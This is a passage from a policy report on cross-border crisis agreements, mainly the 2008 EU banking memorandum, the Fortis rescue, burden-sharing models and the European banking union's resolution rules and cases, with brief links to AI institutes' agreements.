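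Even the question of which pathogens would trigger the rules is unsettled. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the advocacy group Third World Network, quotes a draft that defines a "pathogen with pandemic potential" by its capacity for sustained spread among people. Negotiators had not yet decided whether to add a list of pathogens or whether to exclude influenza.

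The members had planned to finish the annex by May 2026, but gave themselves another year. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Anne-Claire Amprou, the French ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks in November. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), issued on 13 November after the latest round, confirms the new target of the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Ratification would come after that, so the agreement is unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

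The United States is also outside this process. Trump's January 2025 order ended American participation in the negotiations and declared that the agreement would not bind the country. American companies, which include some of the largest vaccine makers, might still sign contracts with WHO. But the US government would have no duty under the agreement to let their doses leave the country during a pandemic.

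## The Fortis bank rescue of 2008 under a non-binding European memorandum

Unlike the nuclear conventions and the health regulations, the AI institutes' memoranda are not binding. The closest test of a non-binding agreement on crisis cooperation comes from banking. On 1 June 2008 a memorandum took effect among the finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors of all 27 EU countries, setting out how they would manage the failure of a bank operating in several of those countries. Less than four months later, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had to rescue Fortis, which had large operations in all three. They agreed on a joint plan over a weekend, but it lasted only four days.

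### What the memorandum promised

The European Union's *Memorandum of Understanding on Cooperation Between the Financial Supervisory Authorities, Central Banks* (2008) is far more detailed than anything the AI institutes have published. Unlike the institutes' agreements, it defines the crises it covers. Its principles apply when a bank with substantial business in several countries has severe problems, risks insolvency and threatens the financial system of at least one of them. Any authority that notices a serious disturbance informs a coordinator "as soon as practicable", and the coordinator tells the others. The coordinator is normally from the bank's home country, whose supervisor oversees the whole group. The parties also keep lists of senior contacts, consult each other before making public statements and rehearse crises together.

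The memorandum's introduction states that it "does not create any legal commitment for any of the Parties to intervene". Section 10 adds that its provisions are "not legally binding" and cannot give rise to legal claims. Elsewhere the parties "agree", "commit themselves" and "shall" do various things, words that the Australian foreign ministry tells its officials to keep out of an MoU. Despite this wording, Section 10 makes clear that the parties did not intend the memorandum to be legally binding.

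The memorandum gives a principle for sharing the cost of a rescue but no formula. If a rescue uses public money, the affected states share the net cost "on the basis of equitable and balanced criteria", which take into account the economic damage in each country and the division of supervisory powers between them. An annex suggests using each country's share of the bank's deposits, assets, revenue and payment flows as indicators, but says the nature of the crisis will determine which ones to use. A government whose country held 60% of a bank's deposits but 40% of its assets would prefer to split the cost by assets, and the memorandum has no rule for resolving a disagreement over this. The home country's finance ministry proposes a split "if needed".

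van Lelyveld and Spaltro (2011), in *Coordinating Bank Failure Costs and Financial Stability*, a Dutch central bank working paper, describe a distinction that fits this text. A burden-sharing principle commits states to share a cost without saying how. A burden-sharing rule fixes the criteria in advance. The memorandum is a principle.

The memorandum encouraged countries that shared a large bank to sign a more specific agreement and set up a standing group of their authorities. A model agreement in the annex includes an optional panel of at least three independent experts, which could find that a party had not kept its promises, give it time to comply and then decide whether to tell other EU authorities or the public. This would have been a form of enforcement without legal force. According to the Central Bank of Iceland, the Nordic and Baltic countries set up the first of these standing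 groups in 2010. The three countries that shared Fortis therefore had none in September 2008.

### Eleven days in 2008

Fortis was a Belgian–Dutch banking and insurance group with €876 billion in assets. In 2007 it joined Royal Bank of Scotland and the Spanish bank Santander in buying ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, and took over part of its business. By June 2008 investors doubted that Fortis could finance the purchase. Its share price fell all summer, and in late September large clients began to withdraw their deposits. The dates and sums below come from Yale's *Belgium*, a case study of the rescue.

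| 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September | The Belgian supervisor tells Fortis to consider immediate measures against the run |
| 26 September | The board concludes that it cannot raise enough money privately and expects to be €30 billion short on Monday morning |
| 27–29 September | The three governments and the European Central Bank (ECB) hold talks, then announce an €11.2 billion injection of capital |
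| 29 September | Belgium's central bank lends Fortis about €50 billion overnight |
| 29 September – 3 October | Withdrawals increase, other banks still refuse to lend, and the Dutch fail to find a buyer for the ABN AMRO business |
| 3 October | The Dutch government buys all of Fortis's Dutch operations for €16.8 billion |
| 5 October | Belgium buys the rest of the Belgian bank and announces the sale of 75% of it to the French bank BNP Paribas |

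Under the joint plan, each state was to put money into the Fortis bank on its own territory in return for a 49% stake. Belgium would contribute €4.7 billion, the Netherlands €4 billion and Luxembourg €2.5 billion, the last as a loan convertible into shares. The Dutch contribution did not cover the ABN AMRO business. Because the investments were separate and there was no common fund, each government could buy a larger stake, or none, without the others. This made the plan quick to negotiate and easy to leave.

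The €11.2 billion plan addressed the bank's capital, which absorbs losses, but the immediate danger was that Fortis would run out of cash. The sum was equal to about 1.3% of the bank's assets. The Belgian prime minister said the rescue should show savers and investors that Fortis would not be allowed to fail, but they kept withdrawing their money.

On 3 October the Dutch prime minister justified the purchase by saying that most of the group's problems lay in the Belgian bank and that the Netherlands wanted to protect the Dutch business from them. Belgium then looked for a large bank to take over the rest, but only BNP Paribas showed interest.

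### What each party paid and gained

The three states ended up paying more than twice as much as they had announced.

| State | Joint plan (€ billion) | Eventual outlay (€ billion) | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 4.7 | 9.4 | 99.9% of the Belgian bank, most of it then exchanged for BNP Paribas shares |
| Netherlands | 4.0 | 16.8 | Full ownership of the Dutch banking and insurance operations, including the ABN AMRO business |
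| Luxembourg | 2.5 | 2.5 | A stake in the Luxembourg bank, of which BNP Paribas took majority control |
| Total | 11.2 | 28.7 | |

The two totals cover different things, because the Dutch bought a much larger business than they had first agreed to support. All three governments received assets in return for their money, so the outlay was not a loss.

The Netherlands gained control and could protect Dutch depositors without waiting for Belgian decisions or paying for losses elsewhere in the group. But it paid more than four times its original contribution and took on the ABN AMRO business, for which no private buyer had emerged in time. According to Yale's summary, a Dutch parliamentary inquiry later found that the governments had intervened extremely late, paid too high a price in the first plan, and given too little thought to alternatives, such as selling the ABN AMRO business to the Dutch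 bank ING.

Belgium was left with the weaker part of the group and had days to find a solution for it. BNP Paribas paid for its 75% of the Belgian bank in new shares worth €8.3 billion, which lost much of their value before the sale closed in May 2009. Belgium did better over a longer period, though nobody could have counted on that in October 2008. It sold its remaining quarter of the bank for €3.3 billion in 2013 and about half of its BNP Paribas shares for €4.1 billion, and in October 2023 the shares it still held were worth about €3.4 billion. The total is €10.8 billion against an outlay of €9.4 billion, before dividends and the cost of financing the investment for up to 15 years.

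Depositors and other creditors lost nothing. The memorandum had said that creditors and uninsured depositors "should expect to face losses", but Belgium had no legal power to impose losses on them or on shareholders. Shareholders sued under Belgian law, and in December 2008 the Brussels Court of Appeal suspended the sale to BNP Paribas and ruled that they had to vote on it, as well as on the sales to the Dutch and Belgian states. They rejected the first terms and approved new ones only on 28 April 2009, which held up the rescue. The memorandum gave no government a legal claim against another.

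### Why states rescue too few banks

In *Burden sharing in a banking crisis in Europe*, Goodhart and Schoenmaker (2006) had warned of this kind of trouble two years earlier. Dirk Schoenmaker was then a deputy director at the Dutch finance ministry, which later signed the memorandum. The paper's argument rests on a model that the economist Xavier Freixas published in 2003.

A bank rescue is efficient if its total benefits exceed its cost. The benefits are the damage it prevents, such as a loss of credit to businesses or the failure of other banks. If the bank operates in one country, a single government weighs all the benefits against the cost, but if it operates in several, each government counts only the benefits at home. With a cost of C and benefits of b₁, b₂ and b₃ in three states, the rescue is efficient if b₁ + b₂ + b₃ > C, but a state will pay for it alone only if its own benefit is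 greater than C.

Suppose a rescue costs 100 and is worth 60 to state A, 50 to state B and 30 to state C. The total benefit is 140, so the three together would gain 40, but no state would pay the whole 100 alone. If they split the cost in proportion to benefit, A would pay 60/140 of it, B 50/140 and C 30/140.

| State | Benefit | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 43 | 17 |
| B | 50 | 36 | 14 |
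| C | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Total | 140 | 100 | 40 |

Every state is better off with this key than without a rescue, yet the states may well fail to agree on it once the bank is in trouble. Only each government knows what the rescue is worth to it, and it pays less if it understates that benefit. If C claims a benefit of 10 and the others tell the truth, C pays 8 instead of 21. If all three understate their benefits and claim 40, 30 and 10, the total is 80. The rescue then appears to cost more than it is worth, and the bank closes.

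C could also refuse to pay anything. A and B together gain 110 from a rescue that costs 100, so they would still be better off going ahead, and C would benefit without paying. A and B would then have a combined net gain of 10 instead of 31. B cannot safely do the same, because A and C together gain only 90 and would let the bank fail.

Even honest governments can disagree over how to share the cost, because the proportional key is only one of many splits that leave everyone better off. A, for example, could pay anything from 20 to 60 without making the rescue a bad deal for any of the three. Officials could normally spend months negotiating, but depositors withdraw their money within days. The cost may rise during the talks, and if it passes 140, no split can make the rescue worthwhile for all three.

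Goodhart and Schoenmaker conclude that if governments bargain only once a bank is failing, the largest state, almost always the home country, is left to choose between paying for everything and letting the bank close. Schoenmaker (2010), in *Burden sharing*, also explains why goodwill does not solve the problem. Supervisors deal with each other all the time, so one who cheats will suffer for it later. But bank failures on this scale are rare, and a government that behaves badly in one may not need its partners' help again for decades.

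Fortis fits the model only in part. The three governments did agree on a split in a weekend, and none of them let the bank close. But in the model, states either save the whole bank or abandon it, whereas the Netherlands could also save only its own part. If B can protect the bank's business on its territory for 45, it gains 5 for certain. Under the joint plan, it pays 36 whether or not the plan works, and receives a benefit of 50 only if it does. The joint plan is therefore better for B only if its chance of success is above 82%. After four days of continued withdrawals, few people in The Hague can have rated the Fortis plan's chances that highly.

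### A general fund or a key for each bank

Goodhart and Schoenmaker's remedy was to settle the split before any bank was in trouble. They compared two schemes.

The first was a general fund to which all participating countries would contribute, whether or not the failing bank did business there. The ECB would issue bonds to recapitalise the bank, and governments would use their central banks' income from issuing money to cover the interest and losses. Each country's share would follow the ECB's capital key, which averages the country's shares of the EU's GDP and population. In one example, a typical large bank with €20 billion of capital loses all of it and €10 billion more, so the rescue takes €30 billion. With interest at 5% and €15 billion written off over four years, the annual cost is €5.25 billion. Germany would pay €1.11 billion of that and France €0.78 billion. Poland, with 5.1% of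 the key, would owe about €270 million a year even if the bank had no Polish customers.

That last figure shows the scheme's main weakness. Countries with sound banks would have little reason to join, because they would be subsidising countries with weak ones. Supervisors might also be less careful if other countries shared the cost of their mistakes.

The second scheme, specific sharing, charges only the countries where the failing bank operates, in proportion to its assets there. A €15.9 billion rescue of the Nordic bank Nordea would have cost Sweden €4.9 billion, Denmark €4.3 billion, Finland €3.5 billion, Norway €2.4 billion and other countries €0.8 billion. Because a government might press a weak bank to move assets abroad, the shares would be based on the last audited accounts from before the crisis. Countries with less than 5% of the bank's assets would not attend the crisis meeting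 unless the bank made up a large part, perhaps 15%, of their banking system.

Specific sharing works badly for banks with much of their business outside the participating states. Britain had 32% of HSBC's assets but would have had to raise €54.8 billion of the €74.1 billion needed to rescue it, because the Asian and American countries where HSBC operated were not in the scheme. Van Lelyveld and Spaltro also estimated, with data from 2008, that smaller and eastern European countries would pay more under specific sharing than if the home country paid for everything, because they host foreign banks but have no large international banks of their own.

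A later version, *Fiscal Burden Sharing in Cross-Border Banking Crises* (Goodhart and Schoenmaker, 2009), favors specific sharing because the countries that benefit are the ones that pay. It also considers a mixture, with 10% of the cost coming from a general fund and 90% from specific sharing.

Some experts doubted that governments should fix anything in advance. Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, an Italian central banker, had argued in 1999 that emergencies always contain something unpredictable, so rules written beforehand will not fit them. He also thought that banks would take fewer risks if they could not tell what the authorities would do. Schoenmaker replied that governments can keep banks guessing about whether they will step in and still publish how they would split the bill. Padoa-Schioppa's objection about unpredictability is harder to answer, because an unexpectedly large bill might exceed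 what a small state can pay, even if it has agreed to pay a share.

Goodhart and Schoenmaker did not think an MoU would work for such a key, because MoUs are "not enforceable". They wanted EU legislation, which courts can enforce, and pointed out that a wider treaty would be much harder to negotiate and enforce.

### Why the joint plan came apart

Fortis is mixed evidence against non-binding agreements. The states had a non-binding text and one of them left the joint plan, but several things besides a binding text were missing.

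The governments concerned all knew about the problem, unlike Sweden in 1986 or Australia in 2026. The *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010), from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, notes that the Dutch and Belgian authorities had long shared information about Fortis. They still disagreed about how serious and urgent the situation was. The memorandum's common template for assessing a crisis, in which authorities score its effects from 0 (no impact) to 3 (very severe), was meant to prevent this. A shared template helps officials compare their judgements, but it gives them no reason to agree when each government is worried about different depositors.

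In the final week, there was only a weekend between the board's conclusion and the opening of the markets. But Fortis's difficulties had been visible since June, and the memorandum had taken effect on the first of that month. The three countries could have used the summer to form a standing group, estimate the possible cost and discuss how to divide it. However, they would have had to start almost from nothing, and a group only weeks old might not have done much better.

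The lack of a key mattered, but not in the way the model suggests, because the governments divided the first bill without one. They agreed on three fixed sums and made no provision for what would happen if these were too small. A percentage would also have applied to the second bill. Under specific sharing, Belgium would have paid a large share, since on 2004 figures it had about 64% of Fortis's European assets, compared with its 42% share of the joint plan. The purchase of the ABN AMRO business later made the group more Dutch, so an up-to-date key would probably have lowered Belgium's share somewhat and raised the Netherlands'. Finance ministers might also have refused to commit to a percentage of the losses, with no upper limit, of a bank with €876 billion in assets. The cap in the nuclear compensation convention addresses a similar fear.

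Making the same text binding might not have kept the Netherlands in the plan, because the Dutch government could have argued that it had complied. Under the memorandum, the parties should coordinate their measures "without prejudice to any urgent decision" that one of them has to take under its own laws, and buying a collapsing bank was surely urgent. A binding text would have constrained the Dutch only if it had also been precise, for example by obliging each state to fund a stated percentage of any rescue up to a limit. Leaving would then have been a breach, and Belgium could have claimed compensation. Even that might not have been enough, because no court could have ruled within the four days that mattered, and the risk of owing Belgium a few billion euros years later may not have weighed heavily on a government willing to pay €16.8 billion for control of the Dutch business.

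The rescue of Dexia, a Belgian–French bank with a significant presence in Luxembourg, is a useful comparison. On 9 October 2008, six days after the Dutch purchase of the Fortis business, the three governments agreed to guarantee Dexia's borrowing jointly, with Belgium taking 60.5% of the risk, France 36.5% and Luxembourg 3%. The same non-binding memorandum applied, and Belgium and Luxembourg had both been through the Fortis negotiations. Governments can therefore agree on how to split a risk in the middle of a crisis without any legal duty to do so. However, a guarantee is easier to share than a purchase because it requires no money upfront. This one also covered the whole group, so no state could take its own part and leave.

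The Basel Committee concluded that coordination had been difficult "without more convergence and binding agreements" and without aligned incentives. It called the lack of a multinational system for sharing costs a basic reason why governments split up failing banks along national lines. Of these factors, incentives seem to explain most of the difference between Fortis and Dexia. The Dutch government could separate a valuable business from the group at a price it could afford, and it was accountable to Dutch voters for what happened to that business. These incentives conflicted with its promise to Belgium, which was vague.

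The Belgian government's lack of power over shareholders was a separate problem. No agreement among governments, binding or not, could have given Belgian ministers authority they lacked under Belgian law. This lack of authority delayed the sale to BNP Paribas by months, which would have been dangerous if the bank had still been losing deposits.

Most EU governments eventually dealt with these problems by creating a banking union with common supervision and a shared fund. The Nordic and Baltic countries had already tried a more modest arrangement.

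### The Nordic–Baltic key

On 17 August 2010 Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden signed a *Cooperation agreement on cross-border financial stability, crisis management and resolution* (2010). The signatories again included ministries, central banks and supervisors. A few banks, such as Nordea, Swedbank and Danske Bank, operated across the region, so the failure of one could damage several economies. The agreement builds on the EU memorandum and is also not legally binding, but it contains a formula, which the memorandum does not.

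In the key that Schoenmaker describes, half of a country's share depends on how much of the bank's risk-weighted assets it has. These figures come from official accounts at least 12 months old, which prevents a government from reducing its share once trouble starts. The other half depends on how much responsibility the country has for supervising the bank. A home country has 100% of that responsibility if it supervises the bank's foreign branches on its own, and less if host countries take part through a joint college of supervisors.

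A bank might have 50% of its assets in its home country, 30% in a second country and 20% in a third. If the supervisory weights are 70%, 20% and 10%, the countries pay 60%, 25% and 15% of the cost. If the home country supervises the bank alone, its share rises to 75%, and the others pay 15% and 10%.

The second half of the formula addresses host countries' objection to paying for the mistakes of a supervisor they could not influence, which a key based only on assets ignores. The home country can either share its authority or pay more, and a host country that asks for a greater say takes on more of the cost. Goodhart and Schoenmaker had put the reverse of this idea in a proverb, "he who pays the piper calls the tune". For AI, a comparable key would charge the most to a state that kept sole control over testing a developer's models.

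The eight countries agreed on this two years after Fortis, with no rescue under way, which supports the argument for settling the split early. Agreement was also easier for them because they are neighbours with close economic ties, and each could expect to suffer if a shared bank failed. Britain, with its many foreign banks, would have found a key based on assets much less attractive, because it had 24% of the EU's banking assets in 2004 but only 16.6% of EU GDP.

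No government appears to have used the key, so whether it would survive a real failure is unknown. A state that found its share too high could refuse to pay, and the others would have no legal claim. But it would have to explain why it was rejecting a figure its own finance ministry had helped design, which is harder than disputing what "equitable and balanced" means. Schoenmaker suggested writing the key into each bank's "living will", the plan a bank prepares for its own recovery or closure.

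In January 2018 the Nordic-Baltic Stability Group (2018) replaced the 2010 agreement with a new memorandum. The Norwegian government's *New MoU on a mandate for the Nordic-Baltic Stability Group* confirms that the new memorandum is not legally binding either.

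## The European banking union: shared rules and a shared fund

In 2008 the Dutch government could leave the joint plan for Fortis without breaking any law. Since 2016, euro-area governments have had much less freedom to act alone when a large bank fails. A European agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), decides whether and how to resolve the bank, which means that the authorities take control of it and sell, restructure or close it without ordinary bankruptcy proceedings. The SRB can also draw on a fund that banks have paid into.

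### From a memorandum to binding law

Governments needed four pieces of binding law to replace the 2008 memorandum, and a fifth has yet to take effect.

| Instrument | Legal form | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum on financial stability (2008) | Non-binding | Principles for cooperation and cost-sharing |
| Supervision regulation (2013) | EU law | The ECB supervises banks in participating states |
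| Bank recovery directive (2014) | EU law that each state writes into its own | National authorities can impose losses on shareholders and creditors |
| Single Resolution Mechanism Regulation (2014) | EU law that applies directly | Creates the SRB, its procedure and the Single Resolution Fund |
| Agreement on the Fund (2014) | Treaty among governments | States must hand over the money they collect from banks |
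| Amended treaty on the European Stability Mechanism | Treaty, not in force | A reserve loan for the Fund |

In December 2012 EU leaders declared that a single supervisor would require a single resolution system. Settling on the supervisor first mattered because few governments would have agreed to share the cost of bank failures while other countries' supervisors were still responsible for preventing them.

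### How the SRB decides over a weekend

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 806/2014* (2014) sets three conditions for resolving a bank. The bank must be failing or likely to fail, private or supervisory measures must be unlikely to save it in time, and resolution must be necessary in the public interest. A bank counts as failing if, for example, its debts exceed its assets or it will soon be unable to pay its debts.

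The procedure has five steps:

1. The ECB, after consulting the SRB, declares the bank failing. If the ECB does not act within three days of a warning from the SRB, the SRB can make the finding itself.
2. The SRB checks the other two conditions and adopts a scheme, which specifies what will happen to the bank and how much money the Fund will provide. Officials from the affected countries take part, but if they cannot agree, the SRB's chair and full-time members decide by majority.
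3. The European Commission has 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to it. If the scheme uses the Fund, the Commission must also clear it under the EU's rules on state aid.
4. Within the first 12 hours, the Commission may ask the Council, which represents the member states, to reject the scheme as not in the public interest or to change the Fund's contribution substantially. The Council decides by simple majority before the 24 hours are up.
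5. If the Commission or Council requires changes, the SRB has eight hours to make them. National authorities then carry out the scheme.

If the SRB sent its scheme to Brussels at 9 am on a Saturday, objections would be due by 9 am on Sunday, and the SRB would have to finish any changes by 5 pm, before the Asian markets opened. *Decision 2016/228* (Council of the EU, 2016) allows the Council to act in writing to meet these limits. No single government can veto a scheme, and the bank's home government does not decide whether the bank is failing. By contrast, under the nuclear convention and the health regulations, the state where the problem arises makes the first assessment.

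### Who bears the losses

Shareholders lose their money first, then creditors, starting with those ranked lowest under national insolvency law. The SRB cannot impose losses on deposits of up to €100,000 per person per bank, secured debts, most wages or very short-term loans from other banks. No creditor may lose more than in an ordinary insolvency, and the Fund compensates any who do.

The Fund may lend to a bank in resolution or guarantee its assets, but the regulation forbids using it directly to absorb losses. It can take on losses indirectly, for instance when the SRB exempts some creditors from losses to prevent panic. Even then, shareholders and creditors must first absorb losses equal to at least 8% of the bank's total liabilities and capital. The Fund's contribution is normally limited to a further 5% of that total.

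Suppose a bank has total liabilities of €100 billion and needs €12 billion to cover its losses and rebuild its capital. Shareholders and creditors pay at least €8 billion, and the Fund can pay up to €4 billion. If the bank needs €15 billion, the Fund can pay only €5 billion, and shareholders and creditors pay the other €10 billion. The Fund can pay more than 5% of total liabilities only after the SRB has wiped out or converted into shares all ordinary unsecured debt other than deposits.

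These limits made a common fund easier to accept because they left countries much smaller losses to share. At Fortis, which had a balance sheet of €876 billion, private investors would have had to absorb about €70 billion in losses before the Fund took any. That is more than six times the €11.2 billion the three governments offered in their joint plan. Under the regulation, national budgets are also never liable for the Fund's losses.

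### How banks fill the Fund

The Single Resolution Fund's target is 1% of insured deposits in the participating states, now 21 countries. A February 2014 draft put the figure at €55 billion, according to Agence Europe's *Agreement on the transfer and mutualisation of contributions*. The target has since grown with insured deposits. Banks paid €11.3 billion in 2023, the last year of the build-up, according to the Single Resolution Board's *2023 marks end of ‘build-up’ phase of SRF* (2023). The Fund held over €81 billion at the end of 2025, and the Board expected 2026 to be the third year in a row without contributions.

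Each bank's contribution depends on its liabilities, excluding its own capital and insured deposits, and the SRB adjusts it for risk. If a bank has €200 billion of liabilities besides capital and €120 billion of these are insured deposits, its base is €80 billion. If all banks' bases add up to €16 trillion and the SRB collects €8 billion that year, the bank owes 0.5% of the total, or €40 million, before the risk adjustment. A bank funded mainly by insured deposits therefore pays less than one of the same size that borrows on the markets. If the Fund runs short, the SRB can levy extra contributions of up to three times the normal annual amount.

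### Why the Fund needed a separate treaty

EU law could oblige governments to collect these contributions from their banks. However, according to the preamble of the Council of the EU's *Agreement on the transfer and mutualisation of contributions* (2014), the duty to pass the money on to a common fund "does not derive from the law of the Union", so governments had to create that duty through a separate agreement. According to Agence Europe, Germany imposed this agreement and the European Parliament rejected it in February 2014. The German government probably wanted a firmer legal basis in case of a challenge in its constitutional court. Representatives of 26 states signed the agreement on 21 May 2014, according to the Council of the EU's *Member states sign agreement on bank resolution fund* (2014), and it took effect at the start of 2016.

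The treaty introduced sharing gradually. For up to eight years, each country's contributions went into its own compartment of the Fund. If a bank failed, the compartments of the countries where it operated would pay first. In the first year, those compartments had to be used up before the Fund could draw on 40% of the money in all countries' compartments. This shared portion rose to 60% in the second year and by 6⅔ percentage points a year after that, until the compartments merged.

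During these years the treaty also had a sharing key for banks with subsidiaries in several countries, under which each country's compartment paid in proportion to what the bank's local companies had contributed. If a group had paid €60 million in one country, €30 million in a second and €10 million in a third, the three countries' compartments would have split the cost 60:30:10. A state that thought this unfair could ask the SRB to consider other criteria, and the SRB had to explain any refusal publicly. The system thus began close to Goodhart and Schoenmaker's specific sharing and ended as a version of their general fund, with banks paying instead of governments.

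The treaty also penalises governments that do not transfer the money. The SRB sets a deadline, and if the government misses it, the country's banks lose access to the other countries' contributions until the government complies. Governments can also take each other to the EU's Court of Justice. Exclusion is a credible penalty because the SRB can impose it without waiting for a court, and because any country might need the Fund.

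The governments also protected themselves against later changes by agreeing that the common money can be used only while the EU keeps its rules on private losses at least as strict as they were in 2014. If those rules are weakened against a state's will, that state may argue that the basis of its consent has changed, and another state can then ask the court to decide. The signatories aimed to move the treaty into ordinary EU law by January 2026, ten years after it took effect. As of June 2026, use of the Fund under the regulation still depended on the treaty.

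### Banco Popular

The SRB's first case was Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank. On 6 June 2017 the ECB declared it failing because withdrawals would soon leave it unable to pay its debts (ECB, 2017). The SRB sent its scheme to the Commission at 5.13 the next morning (European Commission, *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246*, 2017), and the Commission endorsed it that day. The SRB wrote down the bank's shares and its riskiest bonds, then transferred the bank to Santander, a competitor, for one euro (European Parliament, 2017). All depositors kept their money, and neither the Fund nor the Spanish government paid anything.

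Banco Popular's investors had much less power to delay its sale than Fortis's had in 2008, when a Brussels court suspended that bank's sale until shareholders had voted. Banco Popular's shareholders had no vote, and their lawsuits did not stop the transfer. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed five challenges almost five years after the sale (Court of Justice of the EU, *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme*, 2022). According to the Single Resolution Board, the General Court later upheld the board's decision not to compensate investors.

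The Banco Popular case tested the procedure's speed and the authorities' power over investors, but it didn't test whether countries would share a loss, because most of the bank's business was in Spain and Santander was willing to take it over.

### The Veneto banks

On 23 June 2017, the ECB declared two banks in north-eastern Italy failing: Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca. This time the SRB decided that resolution was not in the public interest, because the banks were too small for their failure to threaten financial stability. Italy therefore handled them under its own insolvency law. Over the weekend the government adopted a decree that split the banks, and the large Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo bought the sound parts for a token price.

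The Italian state paid about €4.8 billion in cash and offered guarantees of up to €12 billion. Shareholders and holders of riskier bonds took losses, but ordinary bondholders did not. In a resolution, the rules might have forced losses on ordinary bondholders before the Fund could contribute.

The Commission approved billions in public aid because an unassisted liquidation would have seriously damaged the regional economy. This was legally compatible with the SRB's decision that the banks' failure was too minor for the European procedure, because the SRB had assessed the effect on the financial system as a whole and the Commission the effect on Veneto. With the Commission's approval, the Italian government could therefore spare creditors whom a European resolution might not have spared.

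The regulation also lets a state put capital into a solvent bank, under strict conditions, without treating the bank as failing. Italy used this exception in July 2017, when it committed €5.4 billion to Monte dei Paschi di Siena.

### Sberbank Europe

Sberbank Europe, based in Vienna, belonged to Russia's largest bank. Its customers began withdrawing their money after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within days the ECB declared the Austrian parent and its Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries failing, and the SRB suspended most of their payments while it looked for buyers. On 1 March the SRB transferred the Croatian subsidiary to a Croatian bank and the Slovenian one to a Slovenian bank. It found no public interest in resolving the Austrian parent, which Austria wound up under national law. The Czech and Hungarian subsidiaries were outside the banking union, so their own authorities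 closed them.

The group therefore broke up along national lines, as Fortis had. This time a single authority decided on the split within the banking union, so no government left a joint plan at another's expense. Sberbank Europe was also easier to split up, because its subsidiaries were small and served local customers.

The Fund did not pay in any of these cases and has never absorbed a bank's losses. Nobody knows how governments would react if it spent billions on a bank in another country, although the money would come from banks, not taxpayers.

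### Credit Suisse

Authorities can set aside even a detailed plan, as Switzerland, which is outside the EU and its banking union, did with Credit Suisse in March 2023. After 2008, regulators in Switzerland, Britain and the United States had prepared together for the bank's failure. Under their plan, the Swiss regulator would have imposed losses on shareholders and then converted bonds worth about 57 billion Swiss francs into new shares, leaving the bank's foreign operations open.

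Credit Suisse suffered a run in March 2023. Instead of using the bank's resolution plan, the Swiss government arranged over a weekend for UBS, a rival bank, to buy it for 3 billion francs. The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in emergency loans, and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of possible losses. Ministers feared that using the plan on such a large bank, during a week of turmoil in American banking, would set off a wider crisis.

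The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, later reviewed the case and concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative. It also found unresolved legal obstacles, including uncertainty about how American securities law would apply to converting the bonds. The foreign regulators had helped write the plan, but nothing obliged Switzerland to use it.

The Swiss authorities also departed from the usual order of losses. Holders of about 16 billion francs of the bank's riskiest bonds lost everything, while shareholders received UBS shares. The next day the SRB, the ECB and the European Banking Authority said that in the EU, shareholders would bear losses first. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that writing off the bonds was unlawful, and the Swiss regulator appealed.

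The EU's regulation is stricter than the Swiss plan on the order of losses, but it does not bind the SRB to a bank's resolution plan either. The SRB may depart from the plan if it judges that another course would work better. Some freedom is unavoidable, since nobody can foresee every crisis, but the regulation does fix who makes that judgement and which investors take losses first.

### What remains national and unfinished in 2026

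The largest gap is the backstop. The European Stability Mechanism, the euro countries' joint rescue fund, was to be ready to lend the SRB's Fund about €80 billion from January 2022, roughly doubling its resources. The loan depends on a treaty that every member must ratify, and Italy's parliament voted against ratification in December 2023. According to Eunews' *Pierrakakis pushes for the banking union, which hinges on the ESM* (2026), the Italian government objects to other parts of the treaty, which concern loans to states. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Mes*, of 9 November 2026, reports that Italy is the only country not to have ratified and that nothing suggests it will. Italy cannot veto an SRB scheme, but it has blocked this loan for nearly five years.

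Deposit insurance is also still national. Each country's scheme protects deposits up to the same limit, but if a scheme runs out of money, depositors depend on their own government. The Commission proposed a joint scheme in 2015, but governments have never agreed on it. *The bank-sovereign nexus* (Buch, 2026), a speech by the head of ECB banking supervision, links this to another problem, which is that countries hosting foreign banks' subsidiaries want money to stay there because their own scheme would have to pay if the subsidiary failed. Supervisors can let a group manage its cash across borders, but banks rarely use this option.

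Eurofi's *Breaking the banking union deadlock* (2026), a seminar summary, cites estimates that such barriers affect €225 billion of capital and €250 billion of cash and similar assets. The regulation itself preserves one barrier, since the SRB may exempt a subsidiary from holding its own loss-absorbing funds only if its parent is in the same country. After Fortis, host countries have good reason to want this protection, but it also makes a group easier to break up along national borders.

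In April 2026 the EU published a reform meant partly to prevent a repeat of the Veneto case. The Single Resolution Board says the reform gives authorities more options for small and mid-sized banks. According to the Dutch law firm De Brauw (2026), lawmakers tried to make it easier to use deposit insurance money in resolutions. Most of the new regulation applies only from 11 May 2028 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

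The Commission must also report by the end of 2026 on how banks in resolution can obtain cash. The Fund can lend to them, but Belgium's central bank had to lend Fortis about €50 billion in a single night. A loan of that size would take more than 60% of the Fund.

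## Oil and gas shortages: agreements to share supplies

Governments have made two binding agreements to share fuel in a shortage: a 1974 treaty on oil and a 2017 EU regulation on gas. The parties to the oil treaty have apparently never used its sharing system. When Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, most neighbouring EU countries had not yet agreed on the terms for sharing gas.

### The 1974 oil treaty

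In 1973 oil producers in the Middle East imposed an embargo and cut output, and the price of a barrel rose from about $3 to $12. According to *The International Energy Agency* (Paterson and Fleming, 2021), the importing countries struggled to coordinate and lacked useful information about the market. The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, proposed a permanent group of importers, and by the end of 1974 sixteen governments had founded the International Energy Agency (IEA), which now has 32 members.

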